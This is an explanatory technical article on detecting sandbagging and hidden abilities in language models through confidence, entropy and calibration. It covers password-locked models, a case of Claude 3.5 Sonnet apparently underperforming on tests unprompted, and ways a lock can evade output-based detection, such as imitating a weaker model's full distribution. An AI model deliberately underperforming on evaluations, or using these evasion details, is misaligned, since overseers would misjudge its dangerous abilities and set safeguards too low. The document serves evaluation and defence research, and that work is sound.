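# Detecting hidden or suppressed abilities in language models from confidence and calibration

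## What is hidden, and how confidence is measured

A language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Before releasing a model, developers test it for harmful abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a network, and use the scores to help decide which safeguards to put in place. If a score understates what the model can do, a dangerous model may be released with too few safeguards, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*.

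A model can score badly because it lacks the ability, because the tester asked in an unhelpful way, or because somebody trained it not to show what it can do. The tester sees wrong answers in every case. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define three terms for describing these cases in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it does so under at least one reasonable prompt, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt for translating single French words could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but could not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor when a prompt that brings it out exists but they do not know it. Showing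 that a model lacks an ability is therefore hard, since an untried prompt might bring it out.

Wrong answers carry some further information, because the model also assigns probabilities to everything else it might have written. A model that cannot do a sum might spread its probability over several results, while a model trained to get the sum wrong might put nearly all its probability on one wrong result, or give the right result less often than chance would predict. Experiments are needed to establish whether these patterns occur, and whether they also occur in models with no hidden abilities.

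### Hiding, locking and suppressing

A model is sandbagging when it scores below its real ability on an evaluation because its developer or the model itself intends it to. The simplest way to cause this is to hide an ability outright. A developer can instruct the model to do badly, or can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to do badly on one kind of task or whenever the input looks like a test.

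A password-locked model performs badly at some task unless its input contains a set string or meets a set condition. Researchers like this arrangement because they can prove the ability is there by supplying the password and seeing the same model do well.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or data from a model. Developers usually use it to get rid of an ability, not to conceal it. But Greenblatt and colleagues point to a growing body of work in which such training only hides the ability, so that a clever prompt can still bring it back. A developer may then report a low score in good faith, wrongly believing that the model has lost the ability.

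Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that companies might deliberately hide a model's abilities to avoid regulation restricting what they may release. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, which concealed its cars' high emissions. A model might also hide its own abilities. Tice and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, underperformed on tests without being explicitly told to. Taylor and colleagues add that abilities can be hidden by accident, including through shallow unlearning and through training that stops a model from openly refusing but leaves it quietly underperforming. Accidental cases are not strictly sandbagging, but they mislead evaluators just as much.

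The reason an ability is hidden probably affects how easy it is to find. A developer who wants to fool auditors can train the model against their tests, whereas a developer whose unlearning has failed has no reason to hide what remains. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the deceptive models one team deliberately built for their experiment may be harder to detect than models that come to underperform by accident.

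Sandbagging is also hard to detect because it is a shortfall relative to the model's capability, which may be unknown, as *Propensities Please* (2026) states. To get around this, the experimenters first found questions that a model answered correctly under plain conditions. They then presented the same questions as part of a dangerous-capability test, with a system prompt that gave the model a reason to fail, and checked whether its accuracy dropped. A drop shows a tendency to sandbag, but this method does not help an auditor who has a single low score and no earlier one to compare it with.

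### From next-token probabilities to confidence

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software then picks a token, usually by drawing at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

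The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, it is 0.36. Products of many small numbers soon become too small to work with, so researchers use the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability. It is 0 for a certainty, about −0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and about −4.6 for 0.01, and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the values for its tokens. Because longer answers tend to have lower totals, researchers usually take the average per token, which for the three-token answer corresponds to a probability of about 0.71.

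Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. On a multiple-choice question, this is usually the probability of the chosen letter. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that even this measurement involves choices, such as which tokens count as the answer and how to correct for length. Two laboratories can therefore report different confidences for the same model.

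Entropy describes the whole distribution instead of its top entry. For probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ it is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

measured in bits. It is zero when all the probability sits on one outcome. On a question with four options it reaches its maximum of 2 bits when each has probability 0.25, and a split of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 gives about 0.24. Confidence and entropy usually move in opposite directions, but they can come apart. Suppose the top option has probability 0.5. If one rival holds the other half, the entropy is 1 bit; if three rivals share it equally, the entropy is about 1.8 bits. The difference could matter here, because a model torn between the right answer and one decoy is in a different condition from a model that is guessing.

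A model can also put its confidence into words, as in "I am 80% sure". This stated confidence is generated text and may not match the model's underlying probabilities. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, either one can be accurate while the other is poor, and in models trained to follow instructions, stated confidence is sometimes more accurate. Stated confidence also changes with the phrasing of the question. Its use for detecting concealment is limited because whoever trains a model to give wrong answers can also train it to attach any percentage to them.

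### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Answers given at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

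Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 4 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Below 0.6 | 2 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.08 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.12. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model is overconfident. In the other two bins, the model is slightly underconfident. If we merge the top two bins, overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel, and the ECE of the same ten answers falls to 0.08. With a single bin, it is 0.04. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this sensitivity to binning among the measure's main defects. It is a good reason to distrust small differences in ECE between models that different groups have tested.

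Good calibration is also little evidence of ability. A model that puts 25% on each of four options and is right a quarter of the time has an ECE of zero, as does any model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy. A locked model that imitates a weak model faithfully enough, including its uncertainty, could be perfectly calibrated at the skill level it imitates.

Poor calibration can have innocent causes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that the ordinary training which turns a raw model into a helpful assistant tends to damage calibration even as accuracy rises. They also found no calibration figures in the public reports they checked on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so an auditor who measures an ECE of 0.12 on a new model has little to compare it with.

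### What each kind of access permits

How much of this an evaluator can measure depends on what the developer allows.

| Access | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Text only | Score answers, vary the prompts, ask for stated confidence, estimate probabilities by asking repeatedly |
| Token probabilities | Read confidence directly, compute entropy and calibration |
| Weights (the numbers that training sets) | Inspect the model's internal activity, add random noise to the weights |
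| Permission to fine-tune | Train on correct demonstrations and see whether the score jumps |

Asking a model the same question many times is a poor substitute for seeing its probabilities directly. If an answer has a true probability of 50%, a hundred repeats estimate it only to within about ten percentage points either way. A token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has less than one chance in ten of appearing in those hundred answers. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also argue that log-probabilities give more precise estimates from fewer samples. They explain that companies hesitate to share log-probabilities because outsiders can use them to work out confidential details of a model's architecture.

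Charnock and colleagues call text-only access black-box. Grey-box access adds log-probabilities, some view of the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. White-box access covers all of the model's internals. Tice and colleagues instead use grey-box to mean permission to alter the weights without seeing their values. Fine-tuning does not require having the weights, since the company that holds them can run the training on its own servers.

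Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators more access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. It promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026), including saved copies of models and training data, depending on what each assessment needs.

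### How often a flag is right

A detection test typically gives each model a score, and the tester flags every model that scores above some threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of tampered models that the test flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign models that it flags, so measuring it requires models that are not hiding any ability. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates.

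The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) summarizes a test's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen tampered model scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Calibration researchers use the same statistic for single answers, where it gives the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Because AUC covers every threshold, including many that would produce an intolerable number of false alarms, a test with a respectable AUC can still be useless at the strict settings an auditor needs.

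When a test flags a single model, the likelihood ratio is more informative. It is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, and it measures how much a flag should shift the odds that the model was tampered with. A test that catches 90% of tampered models and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones has a likelihood ratio of 18.

But suppose only 1 model in 100 has been tampered with. Among 10,000 models, the test flags 90 of the 100 tampered ones and 495 of the 9,900 untampered ones. Of the 585 flagged models, 90 have been tampered with, or about 15%. In odds, 1 to 99 multiplied by 18 becomes 18 to 99. A flag therefore raises the probability of tampering from 1% to 15%, but a regulator who treated every flag as proof would be wrong more than five times out of six. A clean result lowers the odds to about 1 to 940.

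A test can easily look better than this in an experiment. In the main round of the game that Taylor and colleagues ran, two of the five models were sandbagging. At that rate, about 92% of the same hypothetical test's flags would be correct.

Combining tests helps if their errors are independent. Two independent flags, each with a likelihood ratio of 18, would raise the 1-in-100 prior to about 77%. Two measures taken from the same output probabilities are unlikely to be independent, because whatever makes confidence look unusual in a model with no hidden abilities will often affect its entropy too.

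If 1 in 100 models has been tampered with, an auditor would need a likelihood ratio of about 890 to be 90% sure that a single flag is correct. With a true-positive rate of 90%, that means a false-positive rate of roughly 0.1%. To demonstrate a rate that low, the auditor would have to test about 3,000 benign models without a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues had ten models, including both tampered and benign ones, and say that this is too few to estimate detection rates.

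## Password-locked models: abilities hidden on purpose

To measure how often a test catches hidden abilities, researchers need models known to have them. An ordinary released model that scores 30% on a chemistry test may or may not be able to score 70%. The builder of a password-locked model can find out what it can do by entering the password. The builder can then give the model to a tester who doesn't have the password, and check the tester's verdict against the known answer.

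A password-locked model uses the same weights with and without the password, so any difference in confidence must come from the password. An auditor who lacks the password cannot make this comparison.

Locked models are weaker evidence about models that nobody has trained to hide anything. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's capability for scheming from its propensity to scheme in *Lessons from a Chimp*. A lock shows only that a model can hide an ability. This limitation matters less for testing a detector, unless the detector picks up something peculiar to artificial locks.

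### Opening a lock without the password

Greenblatt and colleagues trained each password-locked model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password, and a much weaker model's answers when it did not. The strong model was usually the same base model after extra training on the task, which made the hidden ability as large as possible. They had first fine-tuned the weak model on the strong model's answers so that it would at least attempt the problems.

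The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Most training examples for the locked state had other text in its place, such as a remark about swordfish, which made the model less likely to unlock for other unusual openings.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Demonstrations used to unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
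| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Mathematics with written reasoning (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct letters |

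The number before "B" is a model's size in billions of weights. All these models are small by present standards.

The team then fine-tuned each locked model on correct demonstrations without the password, to see how close it would come to its score with the password. On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple choice took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full answer is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorize. A choice among four letters carries at most 2 bits of information, while a worked solution can run to hundreds of tokens.

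Demonstrations in one area also unlocked others. After fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one branch of mathematics, or from one level of difficulty, the model recovered its performance on the rest of mathematics too. On MMLU the transfer was good but varied by subject. In a model with both code and mathematics locked, demonstrations of one raised scores on the other. This happened even when each area had its own password, although those locks were worse even before fine-tuning, with higher scores without the password and lower scores with it. One possible interpretation, according to the team, is that correctness in general is more salient to the model than correctness in a particular subject such as biology.

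This is encouraging for evaluators. An evaluator who cannot write correct answers to the most dangerous questions may be able to write them for easier ones, and that could be enough.

### Where fine-tuning fell short

The results depended on the quality of the demonstrations. On the task of explaining faulty code, no number of reference explanations brought the locked model up to its score with the password. Explanations sampled from the strong model itself brought it very close, so the locked model probably had trouble imitating the reference style. Demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, raised scores above Llama-7B's own level but often left them far below the score with the password. Evaluators may also have only weaker demonstrations when they test a model more able than they are. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 relied on demonstrations from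 an earlier Claude, which weakens the conclusions one can draw from those tests.

Evaluators who can recognize a good answer but not write one can use reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model to favor those of its own answers that earn a reward. In one of the team's versions, expert iteration, the model made 640 attempts per round and then trained on the best 64. Over 50 rounds this recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining faults, provided the weak model being imitated was good enough. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which was so poor that there were too few correct solutions to reward. If a locked model answers correctly once in 10,000 attempts, a round of 640 has only about a 6% chance of producing at least one correct answer.

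Fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, so a lock added by fine-tuning might be unrealistically easy to undo. To check this, the team trained very small models, with 18 million weights, to apply chains of simple functions to four numbers. Some had the lock from the start of training and others acquired it later. The models locked from the start could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as much data as the others.

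Fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers slightly raised the score on two of the four main tasks. This is odd, because such answers could hardly have taught the model anything, and it bears on how firmly locks hold. The MMLU lock was much more prone to this when Greenblatt and colleagues had trained its unlocked state to match another model's probabilities over the four letters than when they trained it on the correct letters alone. They treat the effect as spurious and too small to explain their main results.

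They also acknowledge that their locks are artificial. A password is a simple condition, while a real model's reasons for underperforming could depend on context in complicated ways. They made no special effort to protect the locks against clever prompts, and they did not try to make the locks survive fine-tuning, though a dishonest developer might.

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game*. According to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), Hofstätter's team tried putting worked examples in the prompt, training the model not to refuse, and fine-tuning on demonstrations, and found that methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective. An evaluator with only text access would therefore be unable to use the most effective methods.

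In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, one of the researchers behind the Greenblatt experiments called the ease of unlocking a slight reason to worry less about sandbagging. Jang and colleagues later built locked reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and trained them to follow deliberate strategies for underperforming instead of imitating a weaker model. Some of these models resisted RL, but fine-tuning on correct examples quickly restored the ability. The results are therefore reassuring mostly when evaluators have good demonstrations, which will be scarcest for the abilities that worry them most.

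### Aiming for a score or a weaker model's profile

Someone hiding an ability may aim for a score low enough to avoid extra safeguards but not so low that it attracts attention. Taylor and colleagues cite *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2024), a study of models that underperform selectively, as evidence that models can adjust their performance to resemble a less capable system. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), van der Weij and colleagues also proposed checking for this by comparing accuracy on questions of different difficulty. A weak model should fail mostly on the hard questions, while a model that has only matched its total score might not.

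Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, tested how well this kind of inspection can detect a lowered score. They took Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 90% on a set of 492 four-option questions, and trained a small add-on to its weights to imitate the weaker Qwen3-1.7B. They used no password, but they could adjust the add-on's strength, and switching it off restored the original model. When they aimed for 80% or 60% of the original score, they missed by 1.9 percentage points on average.

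Asking a model to perform at a target level worked much worse. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored above 90% when asked for 80% or 60% of their ability. When asked for 40%, their scores fell to 22% and 13%, respectively.

When the altered Qwen model was set to match the weaker model's total score, it got different questions wrong. It answered 41% of the hardest third correctly, against 15% for the weaker model. Its errors were also concentrated on one answer letter. Among questions that the original model had answered correctly, 46% of the altered model's errors were on a single letter, compared with at most 27% for the real weak model. At the most extreme setting, the figure was 97%. The letter was D in Qwen and A in two Llama models.

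Gan and colleagues found that changes in the logits explained most of the effect. At a moderate setting, the add-on raised the logit for D by 1.14 on average, which multiplies the odds of D against another letter by about three, and moved the other letters' logits much less. The answers that changed were mainly those the original model was least confident about. On those questions, its top two logits had differed by 1.07 on average, so it had favored its first choice by about 3 to 1. Where the answer stayed the same, the average difference was 4.99, or nearly 150 to 1. The add-on had thus left much of the underlying ability in place. When the team subtracted the average shift from the logits on new questions, they recovered 52% to 59% of the lost accuracy.

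Other kinds of task left fewer traces. When the models had to write structured commands for other software, they could not default to a single letter, and the altered Qwen's errors closely resembled the weaker model's. Two human annotators who sorted reasoning mistakes by type also found the same mix in both. Counting letters works only against somebody who has not prepared for it. All these results come from one training run per setting, on models of at most nine billion weights, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The more useful finding is that a weaker model's score is easier to reproduce than its errors.

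### What a lock should do to confidence

Training changes a model's probabilities to reduce a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the training answer. Suppose that, for some group of questions the model cannot tell apart, option $i$ is the training answer in a share $r_i$ of cases, and the model gives it probability $q_i$. The average loss is

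$$L = -\sum_i r_i \ln q_i$$

and it is smallest when $q_i = r_i$ for every option. With random training answers on four options, a model that gives each 0.25 has a loss of 1.39. One that puts 0.7 on a favorite and 0.1 on each of the others has a loss of 1.82. Training therefore pulls the output probabilities toward the mix of answers in the training data, so the effect of a lock on confidence should depend on which answers its builder used.

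To train their password-locked models, Greenblatt and colleagues drew a fresh answer from the weak model for every problem at the start of each pass through the data. Over many passes, the answers to one problem would vary about as much as the weak model's own, so the locked model should come to share the weak model's uncertainty.

In a four-option example, a calibrated, honest weak model gives its favorite option a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.20 each, so the favorite is right on 40% of such questions. A model locked by training on random answers gives every option 0.25. A model locked by training on wrong answers gives the right option 0.02. How it divides the remaining 0.98 depends on whether its builder picked wrong answers at random or used a predictable decoy, so the table gives both versions.

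| Model | Probabilities, largest first | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest weak model | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.92 |
| Lock trained on random answers | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Lock trained on wrong answers, picked at random | 0.327, 0.327, 0.327, 0.02 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.69 |
| Lock trained on wrong answers, one decoy each | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.42 |

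The random-answer lock is calibrated, with an ECE of zero like the honest model's. Its entropy is 2 bits, only 0.08 bits higher than the honest model's, and an honest model that knew nothing about the subject would also reach 2 bits. Only the wrong-answer locks are overconfident. How overconfident they are depends on how predictable their wrong answers are.

A real lock is unlikely to give each option a probability of exactly 0.25, and small differences can matter. Suppose the right option has a probability of 0.26 on every question and the others have just under 0.25. A tester who always takes the most probable option will get a score of 100%, with a confidence of only 0.26. To get a low score from such a lock, its builder has to remove even that slight preference or make the model draw its answers at random.

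A tester who has the answer key can also average the probability that the model gives to the right option. If a model is calibrated on every option, not just its favorite, then options given 0.20 are right 20% of the time, and the average is

$$\sum_i p_i^2 \ge \frac{1}{4}$$

for four options. The honest model's average is 0.16 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.28 and the random lock's is 0.25. The wrong-answer locks have 0.02, which no model calibrated in this fuller sense could produce.

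Gan and colleagues derive a similar limit for plain scores. If a model's choice of letter is unrelated to the right answer, its expected score cannot fall below the share of the rarest letter in the answer key, which is about 25% in a balanced test. When told to score very low, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both dropped to 1.2%. To score that far below guessing, a model has to use the right answer in some way to avoid it. A common misconception could have the same effect on a few questions, so a tester would want to see the pattern across a broad set. A score above the limit is not evidence of honesty, because anyone who knows about the limit can stay above it.

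Some locks aim for a middling score. If a locked model answers 60% of questions correctly but gives 0.95 confidence on every answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.35. A lock that imitates a weaker model's uncertainty could produce the same 60% score with an ECE of zero, so calibration can reveal only some ways of hiding an ability.

### When the outputs match

Imitation leads to a limit that no amount of cleverness in reading outputs can remove. Let $W$ be an honest weak model and $L$ a locked model. Suppose that on every question the tester asks, $L$ gives each possible output the same probability as $W$ does. Let $T$ be any test that works only from those outputs, whether it uses confidence, entropy, calibration, the wording of the answers or all of them together. The test has the same material to work from in both cases, so

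$$\Pr(T \text{ flags } L) = \Pr(T \text{ flags } W)$$

The true-positive rate therefore equals the false-positive rate against honest models like $W$. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a flag does not change the odds of tampering. A stricter threshold would not help, because it would lower both rates together.

Exact equality is an idealization, but a near match is almost as hard to detect. Suppose that for a single sampled answer, the two models' probabilities for any set of outcomes differ by at most $d$. Over $n$ separate questions, the rates at which a test flags the two models can then differ by at most $nd$. With $d$ = 0.001 and 100 questions, that is 10 percentage points, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest models like $W$ can catch at most 15% of locks like $L$. With 10,000 questions, the bound no longer limits the catch rate, and the test may begin to detect small flaws in the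 imitation.

The evaluator would still need to know what to compare the outputs with. Honest weak models behave in many different ways, and the evaluator does not know which of them the locked model imitates. Reading the probabilities directly does not solve this problem. A confidence of 0.41 instead of 0.40 is easy to see, but it is suspicious only if an honest model would have given 0.40.

Experiments are needed to show how close real locks come to this limit. The add-on that Gan and colleagues trained on a weaker model's answers did not come close on multiple choice, but it did much better on software commands. Taylor and colleagues had more success with a model trained to match a weaker one's full output probabilities, which their team's black-box tests did not catch. Because of the limit, failing to find a lock in a model's outputs is weak evidence that none exists, though the limit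 does not show that every lock is undetectable.

The argument assumes that the evaluator uses only outputs, and only on questions where the two models match. It no longer applies if the evaluator uses evidence other than outputs or asks questions where the models differ.

Testers can vary the input to find questions where the locked model fails to imitate a weak one. An easy way is to shuffle the answers while keeping the option letters in place. When Gan and colleagues did this, their altered model still chose D on about two-thirds of questions, while the original and the genuinely weak model spread their choices evenly across the letters. Changing the language or format can also unlock a model. Greenblatt and colleagues locked some models so that they performed well on problems in English and badly on the same kind of problem in Spanish with different mathematical notation. But testers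 have no realistic chance of guessing an arbitrary password. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that locks extended to subjects left out of the locking data, so an unfamiliar topic will not necessarily unlock a model.

A locked model, unlike a weak one, still contains whatever produces the better answers, even if the two models' outputs look the same. Disturbing the weights can make use of this difference. Tice and colleagues proposed that random noise may damage the lock before the ability.

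Fine-tuning is a more direct test of the same difference. A few demonstrations should quickly restore a hidden ability, while a model that really lacks it would have to learn it. But Taylor and colleagues found that a single demonstration sometimes raised the scores of benign models too, so the distinction is less sharp in practice.

Finally, the evaluator may have other evidence of how able the model should be. A 70-billion-parameter model that performs exactly like a good 8-billion-parameter one is suspicious even if every answer looks natural. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) drew on other models' results and on the suspect model's own earlier ones. The method based on other models' results uses them to estimate the difficulty of each question, then flags a model whose pattern of successes and failures is unlikely for its overall level.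 They tried it on models with prompts that announced an evaluation and demanded maximum caution. The test measured whether models refuse harmful requests, so the "ability" in question was a tendency to refuse. The models were not password-locked.

With its threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the first method caught at least 80% of the models that changed their behavior only on some questions, since these had an uneven pattern. A model that becomes more cautious on every question may not show this unevenness. To catch such models, the second method estimates a model's ability from 40 questions, compares it with an earlier estimate for the same model, and flags any change large enough to detect reliably with 40 questions. This works only if the earlier estimate reflects the model's true ability. A new model has no earlier estimate, and if the developer locked a model before anyone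 outside tested it, the earlier estimate would be just as low.

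## How ordinary fine-tuning changes calibration

A lock trained on wrong answers can make a model overconfident, but overconfidence is not a reliable warning sign because many models without a lock are also poorly calibrated. The ordinary fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant can raise expected calibration error (ECE) far more than some deliberate tampering does.

### From raw model to assistant

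In an early example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next token in a large body of text, then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that human raters prefer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the versions before and after RLHF did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that calibration got worse.

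In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why a language model might be calibrated before fine-tuning. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its probability for those answers to 60% would reduce its loss, so training on text should already have made that change if it was easy to learn. It may not be easy with longer answers, because the model has to adjust the probabilities for its first token based on an answer it has not yet written. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect good calibration only where a model's likely final answers are predictable from the question alone. They prove that perfect calibration is equivalent to having no improvement of this kind left to make. They also assume, with partial support, that training finds all the easy improvements.

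They tested the idea in more than 650 evaluations, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the confidence. Nearly all the raw models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the weaker ones were no worse calibrated than the stronger ones. Many instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions) were overconfident. Raw models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were underconfident. On grade-school problems their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only a weak plurality of the 50 samples.

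Instruction tuning usually comes with a chat template, which marks each piece of text as the user's or the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the effects of instruction tuning and the chat template separately on MMLU, the multiple-choice test used in the password-lock experiments.

| Model | ECE, raw | ECE, instruction-tuned | ECE, instruction-tuned with template |
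|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points, roughly tripling ECE. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE.

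These values cover all four options of each question, while many other researchers count only the chosen answer. Suppose a model always puts 0.95 on its chosen answer, splits the rest evenly among the other three, and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is 0.25 if we count only the chosen answer and 0.125 if we count every option.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute the template's effect to an "ownership bias". They showed each model the same answer twice, once marked as its own and once as the user's, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for the model's "own" answer, depending on how they asked. They cite earlier work by other groups to explain the larger effect, which comes from the training itself. One of those groups found that the reward models used in RLHF, which stand in for human raters, give higher scores to confident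 answers whether or not they are right.

### Why rewards lead to overconfidence

Even a perfectly accurate reward can cause overconfidence. Take a group of questions that a model cannot tell apart, where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Training the model to predict the correct answers pulls its probability for A toward 0.6. Now suppose that the model instead earns one point for every right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it chooses A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

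$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is largest at $q = 1$. The best policy is always to answer A, with 100% confidence and 60% accuracy.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. The reward depends only on the total probability the model gives to correct responses, so the model can maximize it by putting all its probability on one of them. They also claim that every optimal solution must do this, which is too strong, because spreading the probability over several correct responses would earn the same reward. Still, the reward does not discourage this concentration, which can carry over to unfamiliar problems where the favored response is wrong.

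One study trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem. On one competition test, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. The study's measure of overconfidence, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, while the ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Under the published formula, the overconfidence measure could never exceed ECE, so the study probably averaged over the overconfident bins alone. The two measures are therefore not directly comparable, though each can be compared before and after training.

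ECE can fall even when confidence stays the same, because it also depends on accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. With average confidence fixed at 0.98, ECE is 0.48 at 50% accuracy and 0.38 at 60%. For such a model, anything that lowers accuracy without lowering confidence raises ECE, so an auditor who sees a higher ECE can't tell from that alone whether the model is concealing an ability, since a harder set of questions could have the same effect.

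### Supervised fine-tuning can damage calibration or restore it

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, using the same loss as the original training on text. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument implies that it should preserve calibration. They compared a base Mistral model, a version of it with supervised fine-tuning, and that fine-tuned version after further training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

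Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) found in *Know When You're Wrong* that supervised fine-tuning can repair a model's calibration after reinforcement learning. They started from a Qwen3-4B model that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained three copies, each by a different method, on the same data from seven tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUC for telling right answers from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
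| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After more reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

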